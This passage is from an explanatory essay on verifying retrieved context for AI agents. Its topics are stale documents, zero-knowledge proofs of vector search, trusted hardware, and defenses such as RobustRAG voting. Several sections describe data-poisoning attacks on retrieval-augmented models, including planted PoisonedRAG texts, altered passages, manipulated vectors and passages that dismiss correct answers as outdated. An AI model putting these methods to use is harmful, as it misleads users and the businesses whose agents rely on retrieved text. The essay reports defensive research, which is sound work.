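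Each of these is enough proof for a program that does the arithmetic itself, but the model reads the result from its context. Whoever controls the whole context can insert a false result or rewrite the record of the model's earlier reasoning. Running code to compute a hash doesn't solve this, because the output comes back through the same software that supplies the context, and the model has to rely on whoever runs it.

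Some proposals accept this and have the developer do the checking. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that an AI company publicly announce an "honesty string", so that models learn about it in training, and then filter it out of all requests except those whose honesty the company has verified. If an outsider typed the string, it would never reach the model. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) also aims to let models trust a company that makes them an honest offer. In the forum version, *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI*, the company would promise not to deceive models between special tags, except that false statements may appear there in early training data and in some tests. Even with a filter against outsiders, the content is only as reliable as the company's promise.

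### How much harm do old versions do?

Sulpovar and colleagues tested their central claim on a small, artificial vault. They took six published documents and wrote an outdated version of each that contradicted the current one on five facts. This gave them 30 questions, each about a fact on which the two versions disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them using documents found in three ways, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers:

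- A *selector*, a query by tags and document type that returns only published documents, led to 29 correct answers (97%).
- A keyword search that could also see the old versions led to 28 (93%).
- A keyword search restricted to published documents led to 27 (90%).

The search with access to outdated documents did slightly better than the one without. The paper explains both of the questions that search failed. On one, about the error format of the company's programming interfaces, the search found the archived standard and the model confidently gave the old answer. On the other, about serious incidents, both keyword searches missed the right document. Only one question out of 30 therefore provides evidence of harm from old versions.

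The selector's lead is just as thin. If it were no better than the restricted search, chance would produce a gap of two questions at least half the time. The selector also had help on the incident question, because its query included the tags "runbook" and "incident", which lead straight to the right document. In an earlier run of ten questions without any outdated documents, the selector led to eight correct answers and keyword search to nine. The selector's advantage in token use is clearer. In the 30-question test, it added an average of 215 tokens to the prompt, against 655 and 725 for the searches, each of which returned three documents per question.

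Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) provide much better evidence in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules, such as medical advice that authorities later withdrew. They took only the questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then gave it one outdated document and asked again. Under neutral instructions, the outdated document overturned 30% of the answers from Meta's Llama and 37% from Alibaba's Qwen. When the models were told to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a stress test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers. An earlier benchmark, *HoH* (2025), likewise found that retrieving outdated passages was riskier than retrieving nothing relevant, because models were more likely to express uncertainty when they had nothing relevant.

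Adding dates to the documents doesn't solve the problem. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the reversals, kept the old document unchanged, and varied only the date on which the model was supposed to answer. The models adapted only modestly. When the prompt explicitly stated when the old advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. This supports ContextNest's decision to keep superseded versions away from agents instead of just labelling them. It also suggests adding an end date to the document header, since the paper's sample header has a creation date and a version number but no date on which the document stops applying. The refund policy needs an end date if, for example, finance knows in November that the limit will fall on December 1.

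### Searches that return different documents each time

Sulpovar and colleagues tested deterministic selection by generating 1,060 documents from ten templates and running 50 queries 20 times each. The selector and keyword search returned the same documents every time. Vector search returned different sets across runs for 40 of the 50 queries.

The vector search used a common index called HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), which links each vector to some of its neighbors. A search follows these links toward the query instead of comparing it with every vector, which is much faster but can miss the nearest one. Two choices made the test demanding. The index was rebuilt after every five runs with the documents in a different order, which changes the links, and the search kept only four candidates (a width of four) while looking for the best three. The paper calls these settings realistic,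 but a width of four is very narrow. In *Exact and Deterministic Patch Descriptor Retrieval via Hierarchical Normalization* (2026), which covers a different kind of data, HNSW found the true nearest neighbor 95–98% of the time with a width of 10 and 99.9% with a width of 50.

The paper also overstates how much the results varied. It measures the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of documents they share by the number that appear in either. Two sets of three documents that share two therefore score 2/4, or 0.5. The average score of 0.611 means that two runs typically shared about two of their three documents. The worst score, 0.21, means that they shared about one, so about two in three documents changed, not nearly four in five as the paper states.

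Using the same index every time would remove much of this variation, though perhaps not all. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) points out that processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order on each run, which slightly changes the rounding.

When an outside search tool supplies documents, ContextNest's log records which ones it returned, along with their hashes, so an auditor can see what the agent received without running the search again. This offers a way to trace the results even when they vary this much, although Sulpovar and colleagues conclude that such a search can't support traceability in any later inspection. To check whether the search was fair, the auditor needs either to rerun it, which requires repeatable results, or to have a proof that the operator carried it out correctly. A system called Atlas aims to provide such a proof.

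### An approver who accepts misinformation

The ContextNest paper says that the system doesn't prevent tampering by people with write access, keep documents confidential, keep the storage available, or address "social attacks such as a steward approving misinformation". (A steward is responsible for part of the vault.) It leaves this last problem to review procedures built on top of the specification.

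Even without an attack, a colleague could in good faith approve the $500 limit that finance had typed instead of $50. The rule guarantees that a second person was involved, or at least a second account, since the vault typically identifies people by e-mail address. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the number against another source. The $500 limit looks plausible in the draft, so a colleague who doesn't open the minutes of the directors' meeting could miss the mistake.

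Suppose 3% of drafts contain a wrong figure. Reviewers who consult the minutes might catch nine out of ten of these, leaving 0.3% of published documents wrong, while reviewers who read only the draft might catch one out of ten, leaving 2.7% wrong. The vault records both kinds of review in the same way, as an approval with a name, a time and a valid hash. Rhodes and Kang, who work for a company that makes signed packages of documents and evidence, report in *Beyond the Document* (2026) that the hashes in their four test packages matched, but they state that this validates neither the approver's identity nor the accuracy of the facts.

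An approval would be worth more if the reviewer also had to name the source they checked the draft against. An auditor could then look for the figure in the minutes, and a company could measure how often its reviewers had consulted anything besides the draft.

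## Atlas: proving that a search was carried out correctly

A log can record which documents a search returned, but not which ones it should have returned. This matters most when another company runs the search. Suppose the furniture retailer's purchasing agent is about to order 200 chairs of a model called the Alder. It asks a commercial search service whether anyone has recalled the chair, and receives a short list of passages. The service holds the index and runs the search, so the agent sees only the list.

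Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *V3DB* that such a service may have reasons to manipulate its results. It could suppress items unfavorable to a sponsor, answer from an old copy of its data, or stop each search early to save computing time. The client can't detect any of this from the list, and an honest service can't easily prove that it did none of these things, because its index is often secret or under license.

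### A walk through twelve passages

Comparing a query with 100 million vectors of 128 numbers each would take 12.8 billion multiplications, so most large services use an approximate method such as HNSW, the linked index from the ContextNest test.

HNSW arranges its links in layers. The bottom layer contains every vector, and each higher layer contains a small fraction of the vectors in the layer below. The search starts at a fixed point in the top layer and keeps moving to the neighbor nearest to the query. When no neighbor is nearer than the current point, the search drops down a layer. In the bottom layer it keeps several candidates at once, and the number it keeps is the *beam width*.

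Suppose the service's index has twelve passages, and the beam width is two. The top layer contains only A and C, which are linked. These are the bottom-layer links of the eight passages that matter here:

| Passage | Distance to the query | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | B, C, I |
| B | 7 | A, D, J |
| C | 6 | A, D, E |
| D | 4 | B, C, F |
| E | 3 | C, G |
| F | 1 | D, H |
| G | 5 | E, K |
| H | 8 | F, L |

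The search proceeds as follows:

1. It starts at A in the top layer and moves to C, which is nearer. C has no nearer neighbor there, so the search drops to the bottom layer.
2. It explores C, which leads to A, D and E, and keeps the two nearest candidates, E and D.
3. It explores E, the nearer of the two. E leads to G, which is too far away to replace either candidate.
4. It explores D, which leads to B and F. F replaces D.
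5. It explores F, which leads only to H. No unexplored candidate remains, so the search returns F.

The search never measures the distance to I, J, K or L. Suppose F is the recall notice and E is the manufacturer's brochure. A service that stopped after step 3 would return the brochure. A search with a beam width of one would also return it, because none of E's neighbors is closer to the query than E is. A check therefore has to cover the search settings as well as the data.

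### Letting the client repeat the search

The simplest check is to let the client repeat the search. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a basic version of this check. The data owner builds the index, hashes its entries into a tree like a transparency log's, and signs the root. For each query, the company hosting the index sends the client every vector the search compared with the query, along with its links and the hashes that tie it to the root. On about a million text vectors of 3,072 numbers each, this evidence came to 77.61 MB for one query, and the vectors made up 93% of it.

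The paper's scheme, VIDA, replaces each vector with a short commitment. The squared distance between a vector *x* and a query *q* is ‖*x*‖² + ‖*q*‖² − 2*x*·*q*, so the client needs only the length of *x* and the product *x*·*q*. One combined proof shows that all the products are correct. On a simulated 4G connection, a query took 0.63 seconds, compared with 16.7 seconds for an earlier method that sends the vectors.

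VIDA assumes that the data owner is honest and only the host may cheat. This would suit the retailer if it built an index of its own documents and rented a server to host it. But the recall service owns its index, so no independent owner can sign it, and the service would probably not want to show clients the index's contents piece by piece.

### Proving a computation without showing the data

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove that a program ran correctly, the prover records every step as rows of numbers and writes the program's rules as equations the rows must satisfy. It then treats each column as the values of a polynomial, commits to the polynomials, and shows that the equations hold at a randomly chosen point.

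Checking one point is enough because two different polynomials of degree below a million agree at fewer than a million points, and Atlas's number system has about 10⁷⁶ points to choose from. A false record would therefore almost certainly fail the check. The verifier sees only a few values, which the prover masks with random numbers.

Proving a search is difficult because the equations must be fixed before the query arrives. In a small example from Qiu and colleagues, a program chooses between two results, *x*₀ and *x*₁. The equation *b*(*b* − 1) = 0 forces *b* to be 0 or 1, and *y* = (1 − *b*)*x*₀ + *bx*₁ then selects the result. An ordinary program computes only the branch it needs, but the prover must account for both branches and pad every loop to a length set in advance. Several earlier systems avoided HNSW because it consists largely of choices and loops of unknown length.

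### The statement that Atlas proves

Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, present a system that proves HNSW searches. The provider first publishes a commitment *c* to its index *G*. The client then sends a query *q* and receives a result *R* with a proof that the provider knows an index *G* for which

*R* = HNSW-Search(*G*, *q*; *ef*, *k*) and *c* = Commit(*G*)

Here *ef* is the beam width and *k* is the number of results. Everything except *G* is public. HNSW has no shortcut for confirming a result, so the proof has to cover the whole search, including the links it followed, the distances it measured and the candidates it kept. Three techniques make such a proof practical.

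The first moves work to a preparation phase. Every vector and link in the walk has to match the committed index, and a simple check would read the entire index for each query. Atlas instead uses a *lookup argument*, which shows that certain values all occur in a table. Suppose the table holds 3, 5 and 8, and the walk used 5, 5 and 8. For a random number *γ*, the prover shows that

1/(*γ*+5) + 1/(*γ*+5) + 1/(*γ*+8) = 0/(*γ*+3) + 2/(*γ*+5) + 1/(*γ*+8)

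The numerators on the right count how often the walk used each row. If the walk had used 6, the left side would contain 1/(*γ*+6), which no choice of counts could reproduce on the right. Rows with a count of zero drop out. The provider also computes in advance the parts that depend on the table, so the work per query depends on the length of the walk.

The preparation takes 9.6 seconds per table column for a million vectors, and 1,411 seconds for 100 million, on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. With 128 numbers per vector and an identifier, the main table has 129 columns. Processing them one after another would take about 21 minutes for the smaller collection and just over two days for the larger one. A provider that adds documents every day would also have to publish new commitments and repeat at least some of this work.

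The second technique gives the search a fixed size. Atlas joins the upper layers into one graph, in which moving down a layer is just another link. In the bottom layer, standard HNSW keeps a list of the best results and a separate, growing queue of places to explore, and it adds neighbors one at a time. Avramov and colleagues prove that one list is enough if each entry is marked as explored or unexplored. Suppose the list has room for two entries and holds distances 5 and 8, and the next neighbors are at 3, 7 and 9. If the program adds 3 first, it rejects 7. If it adds 7 first, it removes 7 when it adds 3. The list ends up as 3 and 5 either way, and although 7 may remain in the queue, the standard search would stop before exploring it.

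Atlas can therefore merge all the neighbors at once, as in the twelve-passage example. In step 4 of that example, Atlas merges candidates E and D with new passages B and F. The proof can verify this merge without repeating the sorting. It shows that the kept pair (F, E) and the discarded pair (D, B) together contain the same four entries as before, that the kept pair is in order, and that neither discarded entry is nearer than E.

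The third technique combines checks that recur at every step, such as whether the passage being explored is among the search's current candidates. Proving each check separately would take a lot of computation, so Atlas attaches the step number to each entry and checks pairs such as (3, E) and (4, D) against one list for the whole walk.

These tags also stop a provider from hiding the recall notice by falsely marking F as already considered, which would make the search ignore it. The proof requires any passage marked this way to have appeared at an earlier step, so it would fail because F had not appeared before. The proof also requires all the passages marked as new to be different from one another, so the provider can't present an old passage as new.

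### How long a proof takes

Avramov and colleagues measured the cost on a 96-core processor, using the smallest settings at which the search ranked the true nearest vector first for more than 90% of queries. This share is called *recall@1*. Four of their six test collections show the range:

| Collection | Vectors | Numbers per vector | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
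| SIFT1M | 1 million | 128 | 0.80 s | 40 ms | 16.5 kB |
| Deep10M | 10 million | 96 | 1.83 s | 58 ms | 14.5 kB |
| BIGANN-100M | 100 million | 128 | 1.98 s | 70 ms | 16.5 kB |
| GIST1M | 1 million | 960 | 36.66 s | 1.94 s | 75.5 kB |

A collection a hundred times larger took only 2.5 times as long, because size adds time only by requiring a wider beam and a longer walk. Longer vectors are a bigger problem than larger collections. All four collections describe images, and the fast results come from short vectors, whereas the text vectors in Zhou and colleagues' test had 3,072 numbers. In a complete RAG system with text, Atlas needed 13.3 seconds per query at its most accurate setting. Compressing the vectors to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with reference answers, by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100. A support agent could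 hardly keep a customer waiting that long, but it could use the passages immediately and check the proof before sending the money.

Atlas also ends searches that reach a maximum number of steps, using the candidates found so far. The provider sets this limit, for instance to cover 95% of test queries. On the collections whose vectors were already whole numbers, recall@1 with this limit was at most 0.8 points below that of ordinary HNSW. The limit is part of the agreed method, so the provider can't lower it for individual queries. But with recall@1 just above 90%, nearly one in ten correctly executed searches can fail to rank the nearest passage first and still have a valid proof.

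### V3DB and proof on demand

V3DB, from March 2026, proves that a different kind of search was carried out correctly, one that already takes the same steps for every query. The provider sorts the vectors into clusters, pads the clusters to equal size, and stores each vector as a short code. The search compares the query with the center of every cluster, scores all the codes in the nearest few clusters, and returns the best. It can't find a passage in any other cluster, however close the passage is to the query.

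On SIFT1M, searches with V3DB's two main settings took about 6 and 29 seconds to prove and had a recall@1 of 45% and 50%. Atlas exceeded 50% recall@1 with a proving time of 0.64 seconds. But recall@1 understates V3DB's usefulness for some applications, since the nearest vector was among its first 100 results for 87% and 96% of queries. A client that fetched 100 passages and reordered them with a second program could recover many of the nearest vectors that V3DB didn't rank first, although it would have to trust or check that program too.

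The low ranking seems to come mainly from the compressed codes. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a cluster search that scores the full vectors, and reports 5.90 seconds for 32 million short vectors and 11.57 seconds for 8 million vectors of 768 numbers. The second figure is well below Atlas's 36.66 seconds for a million vectors of 960 numbers. Clusters may therefore remain competitive for text, although the machines and settings differ and the Atlas paper doesn't compare the two systems. In the paper's own comparisons, Atlas was 2.8 times faster than the system in *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which also proves HNSW searches but reveals how many steps the search took in each layer. Atlas also produced better answers in less proving time than the cluster-based system in *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

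In V3DB, the provider produces a proof only when a client challenges a result, which saves a great deal of computing. A provider could use Atlas in the same way if it kept old versions of its index. If a provider manipulates 2% of its answers and a client challenges 150 at random, the client has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of catching at least one manipulated answer. But if the provider only hides one sponsor's recall notice, and that affects one query in 100,000, 150 random challenges would catch it about 0.15% of the time. The retailer should therefore challenge the answers on which large orders depend, and treat a refusal to supply a proof as a failed check.

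### Trusted hardware

An option that takes less computation is to run the search in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The processor signs an *attestation*, a statement of which program is running there, and the client checks the signature. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), searches for a RAG system ran only 6–7% slower inside Intel's version. *Onyx* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026), which mainly aims to hide queries from the host, reports about 70 searches per second at 12 milliseconds each on one virtual processor core.

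In return, the client has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Rathee and colleagues assume that the processor works correctly, that the program has no security flaws, and that nobody attacks the hardware or the attestation. They also assume that a separate mechanism stops the host from restoring old data. Without it, a service could still answer from last year's index.

The assumption about physical attacks is hard to accept when the provider suspected of cheating owns the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker takes control of the operating system and places a small device between a memory chip and its slot, which takes about three minutes. A provider with a stolen attestation key could vouch for a program that never ran in the protected area.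 Trusted hardware is a reasonable defense against a careless employee or an outside hacker at a large cloud company, but a weak one against a provider with a strong motive to cheat.

Atlas avoids these assumptions but still requires some trust. It uses a type of commitment whose public parameters come from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. Large groups usually generate such parameters together, so that one member deleting their share is enough to prevent this.

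### Valid proofs over a bad index

Atlas proves only that a search was carried out correctly on the committed index. Avramov and colleagues treat whether the index is well formed as a separate matter, and note that other techniques could show that its links connect nearby vectors. Without such a check, the recall service could delete the link between D and F before it publishes its commitment. The recall notice would still be in the index, but no search from C would reach it. The service would return the brochure, as if it had stopped early, but its proof would now be valid.

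The service could also leave the links alone and give the recall notice a vector that doesn't match its text. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, studied this weakness in signed packages that contain both texts and vectors. A common check recomputes each vector and accepts small differences, because computers round numbers differently. On an index of 57,638 documents with compressed vectors, every manipulated vector passed such a check, and the attacker's document came first for 25% of the targeted queries. To fix this, the checker can recompute the compressed vectors and replace the stored ones with its own. It needs the texts to do so, which means a provider with a secret index would have to give an auditor access.

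Atlas's tables hold identifiers, vectors and links but not the passages' text, so a provider could prove that passage F ranked first and then deliver altered text under its identifier. To detect this, the client also needs a committed hash of each passage. V3DB can store these hashes because each record in its index can carry data that the application chooses. Clients also need to know which commitment is current, which Qiu and colleagues leave to signed bulletins or transparency logs.

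Suppose the provider does all of this correctly. The retailer's agent asks how much weight the Alder can hold, and the service returns the manufacturer's brochure and two shop pages. All three give 150 kg. The true limit is 105 kg, but someone at the manufacturer swapped two digits and the shops copied the brochure. The proof still verifies, because the vectors match the texts, the hashes match the pages, and these are the three nearest passages.

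Now suppose the safety regulator publishes the recall notice on December 1, but the service's software never collects it. On December 2 the service commits to an index without the notice. The agent asks about recalls, receives the brochure with a valid proof, and may conclude that there has been no recall. In principle, the provider could prove that a document is absent from the index by committing to a sorted list of document hashes and showing the two neighboring entries between which the missing hash would fall. But the client has to know which document to ask about, so this proof wouldn't help a retailer that doesn't already have the recall notice.

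To find unknown omissions, the client needs a complete list from another source, and nobody has such a list for the open web. If the regulator numbered its notices and signed the list, the service could prove that its index contained every one. The retailer could compare the index of its own documents with a ContextNest checkpoint, which lists everything published when the checkpoint was made.

Suppose 5% of chair models are under recall, the service has collected 80% of the notices, and its search finds 90% of those. If a search finds no notice, the chance that the Alder is under recall falls from 5% to about 1.5%. Atlas prevents the provider from secretly lowering the 90%. If the service collected every notice, the chance would fall to about 0.5%, but a proof of the search can't show whether the collection is complete.

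## False passages in the laboratory: how models respond and how voting helps

The false weight limit for the Alder chair reached the agent with a valid proof. How a model responds to such a passage depends on its instructions and on the other passages in the prompt. Researchers study this by giving models false text along with questions that have known answers.

### Planting a document

Much later work builds on the experiment in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and adds a few texts to the collection. The attacker can't read the collection or query the language model, and in one version of the test knows nothing about the search program either. The attack succeeds only if the search returns the added texts for that question and the model then gives the false answer.

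The researchers added five texts for each of 100 questions to a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Google's PaLM 2 then answered 97% of the questions with the false answer the researchers had chosen. The collection's size didn't protect the model because the system gave it only five passages per question, and about 96% of those were planted. Retrieving more passages helped, but on a second set of questions, HotpotQA, the attack still worked 41% of the time when the system retrieved 50 passages, about 45 of them genuine.

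An operator could easily miss such an attack. Removing duplicate texts by hash had no effect, because each planted text was worded differently. The search returned planted texts for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of those answers changed, so a test with random questions would probably find nothing wrong. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) had already described an effective attack with a single text per question when Zou and colleagues presented their work at the USENIX Security Symposium that year.

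An attacker can also alter a passage after the search has found it, for example in a cache between the database and the model. The altered passage no longer matches the hash of its source, so software that compares the two just before building the prompt will detect the change. A planted document, however, passes the checks from the earlier sections because its hash is correct and the proof of the search that found it is valid. Only rules about who may add documents can keep it out. Research on defenses has mostly neglected this point of entry. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 42 of 64 papers on attacks focus mainly on the collection before the search, but only 4 of 56 papers on defenses do.

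### Altering a passage after the search

Altering passages is a cleaner experiment because the false text is certain to reach the model. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) did this with a small system that runs on a computer with 8 GB of memory. The system used a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and retrieved three passages per question. A program then tried to alter one, two or all three passages by replacing a name (moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Madrid), changing a number, or inserting a negation (Barack Obama "was never the 44th President").

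The study covered 37 distinct questions and 1,911 generated answers, including several control tests. These are the results of the main test:

| Passages altered | Runs | Correct answers lost | Answers repeating a false detail | Answers declining to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

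The third column counts only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passages. The top row contains the runs in which the program found nothing it could alter, so the model received clean text under otherwise identical conditions. The other figures are rough because there were so few questions. For example, the 95% confidence interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5% to 92.0%.

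When the model lost the correct answer, it often replied that it had too little information instead of giving a false one. False details were most common with two altered passages and less common with three, as refusals increased. But a refusal doesn't show that the model rejected the false text, because 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false detail also declined to commit to an answer. The model repeated false names and numbers in 15.2% of runs and repeated inserted negations in only 1.1%, although the automatic scoring probably missed some of the negations.

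The rows also contain different mixes of questions, because the program could only change a number in a passage that had one. When set to change numbers in all three passages, it did so in only 6% of runs. In the top row, the model declined to commit in 31.3% of runs, against 12.2% in a separate test in which every question had clean passages. Evidently, the search had more often returned poor passages for questions whose passages had nothing to alter. Leaving out the questions the model already got wrong reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

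These figures replace those in an earlier version of the study, where a programming error meant that at least one passage was always altered, so the supposedly clean baseline contained a false passage. After a reviewer asked why the baseline looked wrong, Fasolino withdrew it, along with the headline drop in accuracy from 77.9% to 43.5%. That drop had mixed the effect of the attack with a difference between two test conditions.

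Fasolino also withdrew a ranking of the three kinds of alteration and the finding that unsupported answers became rarer under attack. The measure behind that finding counted every refusal as a supported answer, so it improved whenever the model refused more often. It also compared answers with the altered passages, so copying a false statement counted as good support. Fasolino withdrew its advice to retrieve more passages as well, because every test used exactly three.

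### Why the model didn't use its own knowledge

Llama had learned in training where the Eiffel Tower is. In a control test without passages, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.6% when it received clean passages. When it received three true passages about something else, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

The prompt explains much of this. Its instructions were to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to say "Not enough information". If the passages are irrelevant, these instructions allow only a refusal, even when the model could have answered from its training. Without passages, for example, the model named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team, but with the retrieved ones, which evidently didn't name the team, it said it had too little information. If the passages are false, the instructions allow the false answer or a refusal,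 but not the correct answer from training. The 72% therefore mostly measures how closely the model followed its instructions, and is weak evidence about whether false text can persuade a model that is free to disagree.

Developers have good reasons to write such an instruction. A retailer's refund limit isn't in any model's training data, and without the instruction a model may invent one. The advantage of having no passages also depends on the questions, which were about famous people and places. In addition, the test without passages had to use a different instruction. When Ahmed and colleagues gave models up-to-date medical documents, the models corrected 97–100% of the answers they had got wrong on their own.

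The instruction explains only part of the problem, since the same researchers found that models without it still abandoned many correct answers when given outdated documents. Asking a model to assess the document first may not solve the rest, because models sometimes labelled a document superseded or uncertain and still followed it.

### Do stronger models resist?

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 921 questions, each with one planted document. The system retrieved ten passages, and Korn kept only questions for which the search found at least one passage with the right answer. This is a fairer test of judgment than the original PoisonedRAG setup, in which planted texts filled nearly the whole prompt.

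When the search found a plainly written false passage, the model gave the false answer on 49.3% of the questions it had answered correctly without the attack. When the passage also dismissed the right answer as outdated, the rate rose to 81.9%. These rates are stricter than Fasolino's, which include refusals, because they count only cases where the model gave the attacker's answer. GPT-5-mini seldom refused. Under the stronger attack, it presented both answers without choosing in 10.9% of cases and gave no answer in 0.1%. A confident false answer is worse for a user than a refusal because it gives the user no reason to check it.

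Larger models aren't reliably safer either. When Ahmed and colleagues instructed models to follow the document they were given, an outdated document overturned 91% of the correct medical answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 66% of those from the 8-billion-parameter one. On software questions the larger model did better, with 17% of its correct answers overturned compared with 29% for the smaller one. The researchers found no consistent effect of size, and even GPT-5.5 gave up most of its correct medical answers. Unlike this vulnerability to false passages, the frequent refusals in Fasolino's test don't extend well beyond small models.

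The design of the system made more difference. When Korn let the same GPT-5-mini work as an agent that could search repeatedly and compare what it found, the plain false passage succeeded on 14.9% of questions and the stronger one on 43.8%, while the median response time rose from 6.4 to 11.0 seconds. More searching did not make the model more skeptical of the stronger attack's argument. When the agent failed under that attack, 63% of its false answers echoed the attacker's wording, for instance by calling other sources outdated, compared with 34% for the ordinary system.

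A design that uses code to sort through about 2,600 passages reduced the rates to 16.1% and 24.4%. Korn can't tell how much of the reduction came from the method and how much from the many honest passages alongside the false one. Another design gave each passage to a separate copy of the model and let the copies debate. Even without an attack, it failed to settle on an answer for 41.4% of questions, although Korn's version differs from the original and may understate how well the original performs.

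### Letting passages vote

RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), also has the model read each passage separately, but it counts the answers instead of holding a debate. In an ordinary prompt, one passage can discredit all the others. When the model reads each passage alone, a false passage can change only the answer drawn from it, however persuasive it is.

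Suppose the retailer's agent retrieves ten passages on whether the Alder chair is suitable for outdoor use. Read one at a time, eight lead to "no" and two to "yes", so the system answers "no". An attacker who alters a passage can turn a "no" into a "yes", which removes one vote from the majority and adds one to the minority. One altered passage makes the result 7 to 3, and two make it 6 to 4. Three produce a 5 to 5 tie, at which point the system can no longer guarantee the answer. In general, if the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the result is safe against *f* altered passages as long as

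*a* − *f* > *b* + *f*, or *f* < (*a* − *b*)/2

Here (8 − 2)/2 is 3, so the vote withstands two altered passages whatever they say.

Planted passages work differently from altered ones because they push the lowest-ranked passages out of the top ten. If those all say "no", the arithmetic is the same as for altered passages. But if the two "yes" passages rank last, the first two planted ones replace them, and the result stays at 8 to 2. "No" then still wins 6 to 4 with four planted passages, and the vote ties at five. Xiang and colleagues cover every case by counting only the votes of passages that can't be pushed out. The winner among them must lead by more than the number of planted passages.

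Counting answers is harder when they are free text, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" don't match word for word. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each word once per answer, and discards the rare ones. With ten answers and the standard settings, a word must appear in at least two. If only one answer, based on a false passage, names Mount Fuji, "Fuji" is discarded. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages. Another version adds up, across passages, the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. No probability can exceed 1, so one false passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

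### What the guarantee costs

Xiang and colleagues tested ten retrieved passages with at most one malicious one. These are their results for Llama 2, an older model with 7 billion parameters, using a simple vote for multiple choice and the keyword method for the other tasks:

| Task | No passages | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events, multiple choice | 21% | 79% | 78% | 69% |
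| Recent events, short answers | 2% | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| General knowledge, short answers | 10% | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

One planted passage cannot push the result below the figure in the last column, even if the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Ordinary RAG has no such lower limit because one passage may change any answer. On factual questions, voting barely reduced Llama's accuracy. The largest loss on short answers was 7 percentage points, for Mistral, another small model, using the version of voting that adds up probabilities. Scores for the biographies fell more because a list of keywords loses much of what a longer text needs. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

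The guaranteed rates for short answers are low, but they apply to the worst possible passage. Against the PoisonedRAG attack, the keyword method reduced the share of false answers on recent events from 76% to 11%. The guarantee is useful because the limit on votes holds for any text, while a defense that stops today's attack may fail against one designed to get around it.

Calculating the guaranteed share requires the correct answers and a set of clean passages, so it measures performance on a test set. An operator answering a live question has only the votes, some of which may already come from false passages. But the operator can apply the arithmetic for altered passages in reverse. If the vote is 8 to 2 and the operator is confident that an attacker altered no more than two passages, the original vote was at least 6 to 4 for the same answer.

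Two 2026 papers develop this approach further. *PRA-RAG* draws several groups of three passages from the eight that the search returns and combines the results mathematically. Its standard test makes one of the eight passages false (20%, rounded down to a whole passage). *RAGSentinel* proposes a geometric form of consensus and compares it with RobustRAG and other methods.

### When false passages are the majority

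Voting works only if false passages are a limited minority of the search results. More precisely, Xiang and colleagues require useful passages to outnumber malicious ones, and passages that don't address the question don't count. If three of ten retrieved passages are planted and only three of the seven honest ones mention outdoor use, that is enough for a tie. When five of the ten passages in Xiang's test were malicious, the guaranteed accuracy fell to zero. In the original PoisonedRAG setup, where nearly all five retrieved passages were planted, a vote would usually have chosen the false answer almost unanimously.

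The limit also applies to the number of false passages, not the number of attackers. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number of false passages realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. That is plausible for a question that many established sites answer, but much less so for one about an obscure product, where one person can publish most of the pages that mention it. Honest errors can also exceed the limit, especially when passages copy the same source. If each of ten passages had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, at least five would be wrong only about 0.16% of the time. If all ten copied one source with a 10% chance of being wrong, the vote would be wrong 10% of the time.

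Most of the retrieved documents can be outdated even without an attacker. Ahmed and colleagues tested a program that reorders search results by date and relevance. They used sets of one current and two outdated documents, where a simple vote would favor the old answer. The reordering reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but it could favor outdated documents when the dates were wrong. RobustRAG ignores dates and rankings because attackers can manipulate them, so its guarantee protects whatever answer the majority gives. If eight pages repeat last month's refund limit and two contain the new one, the two correct pages can't change the result.

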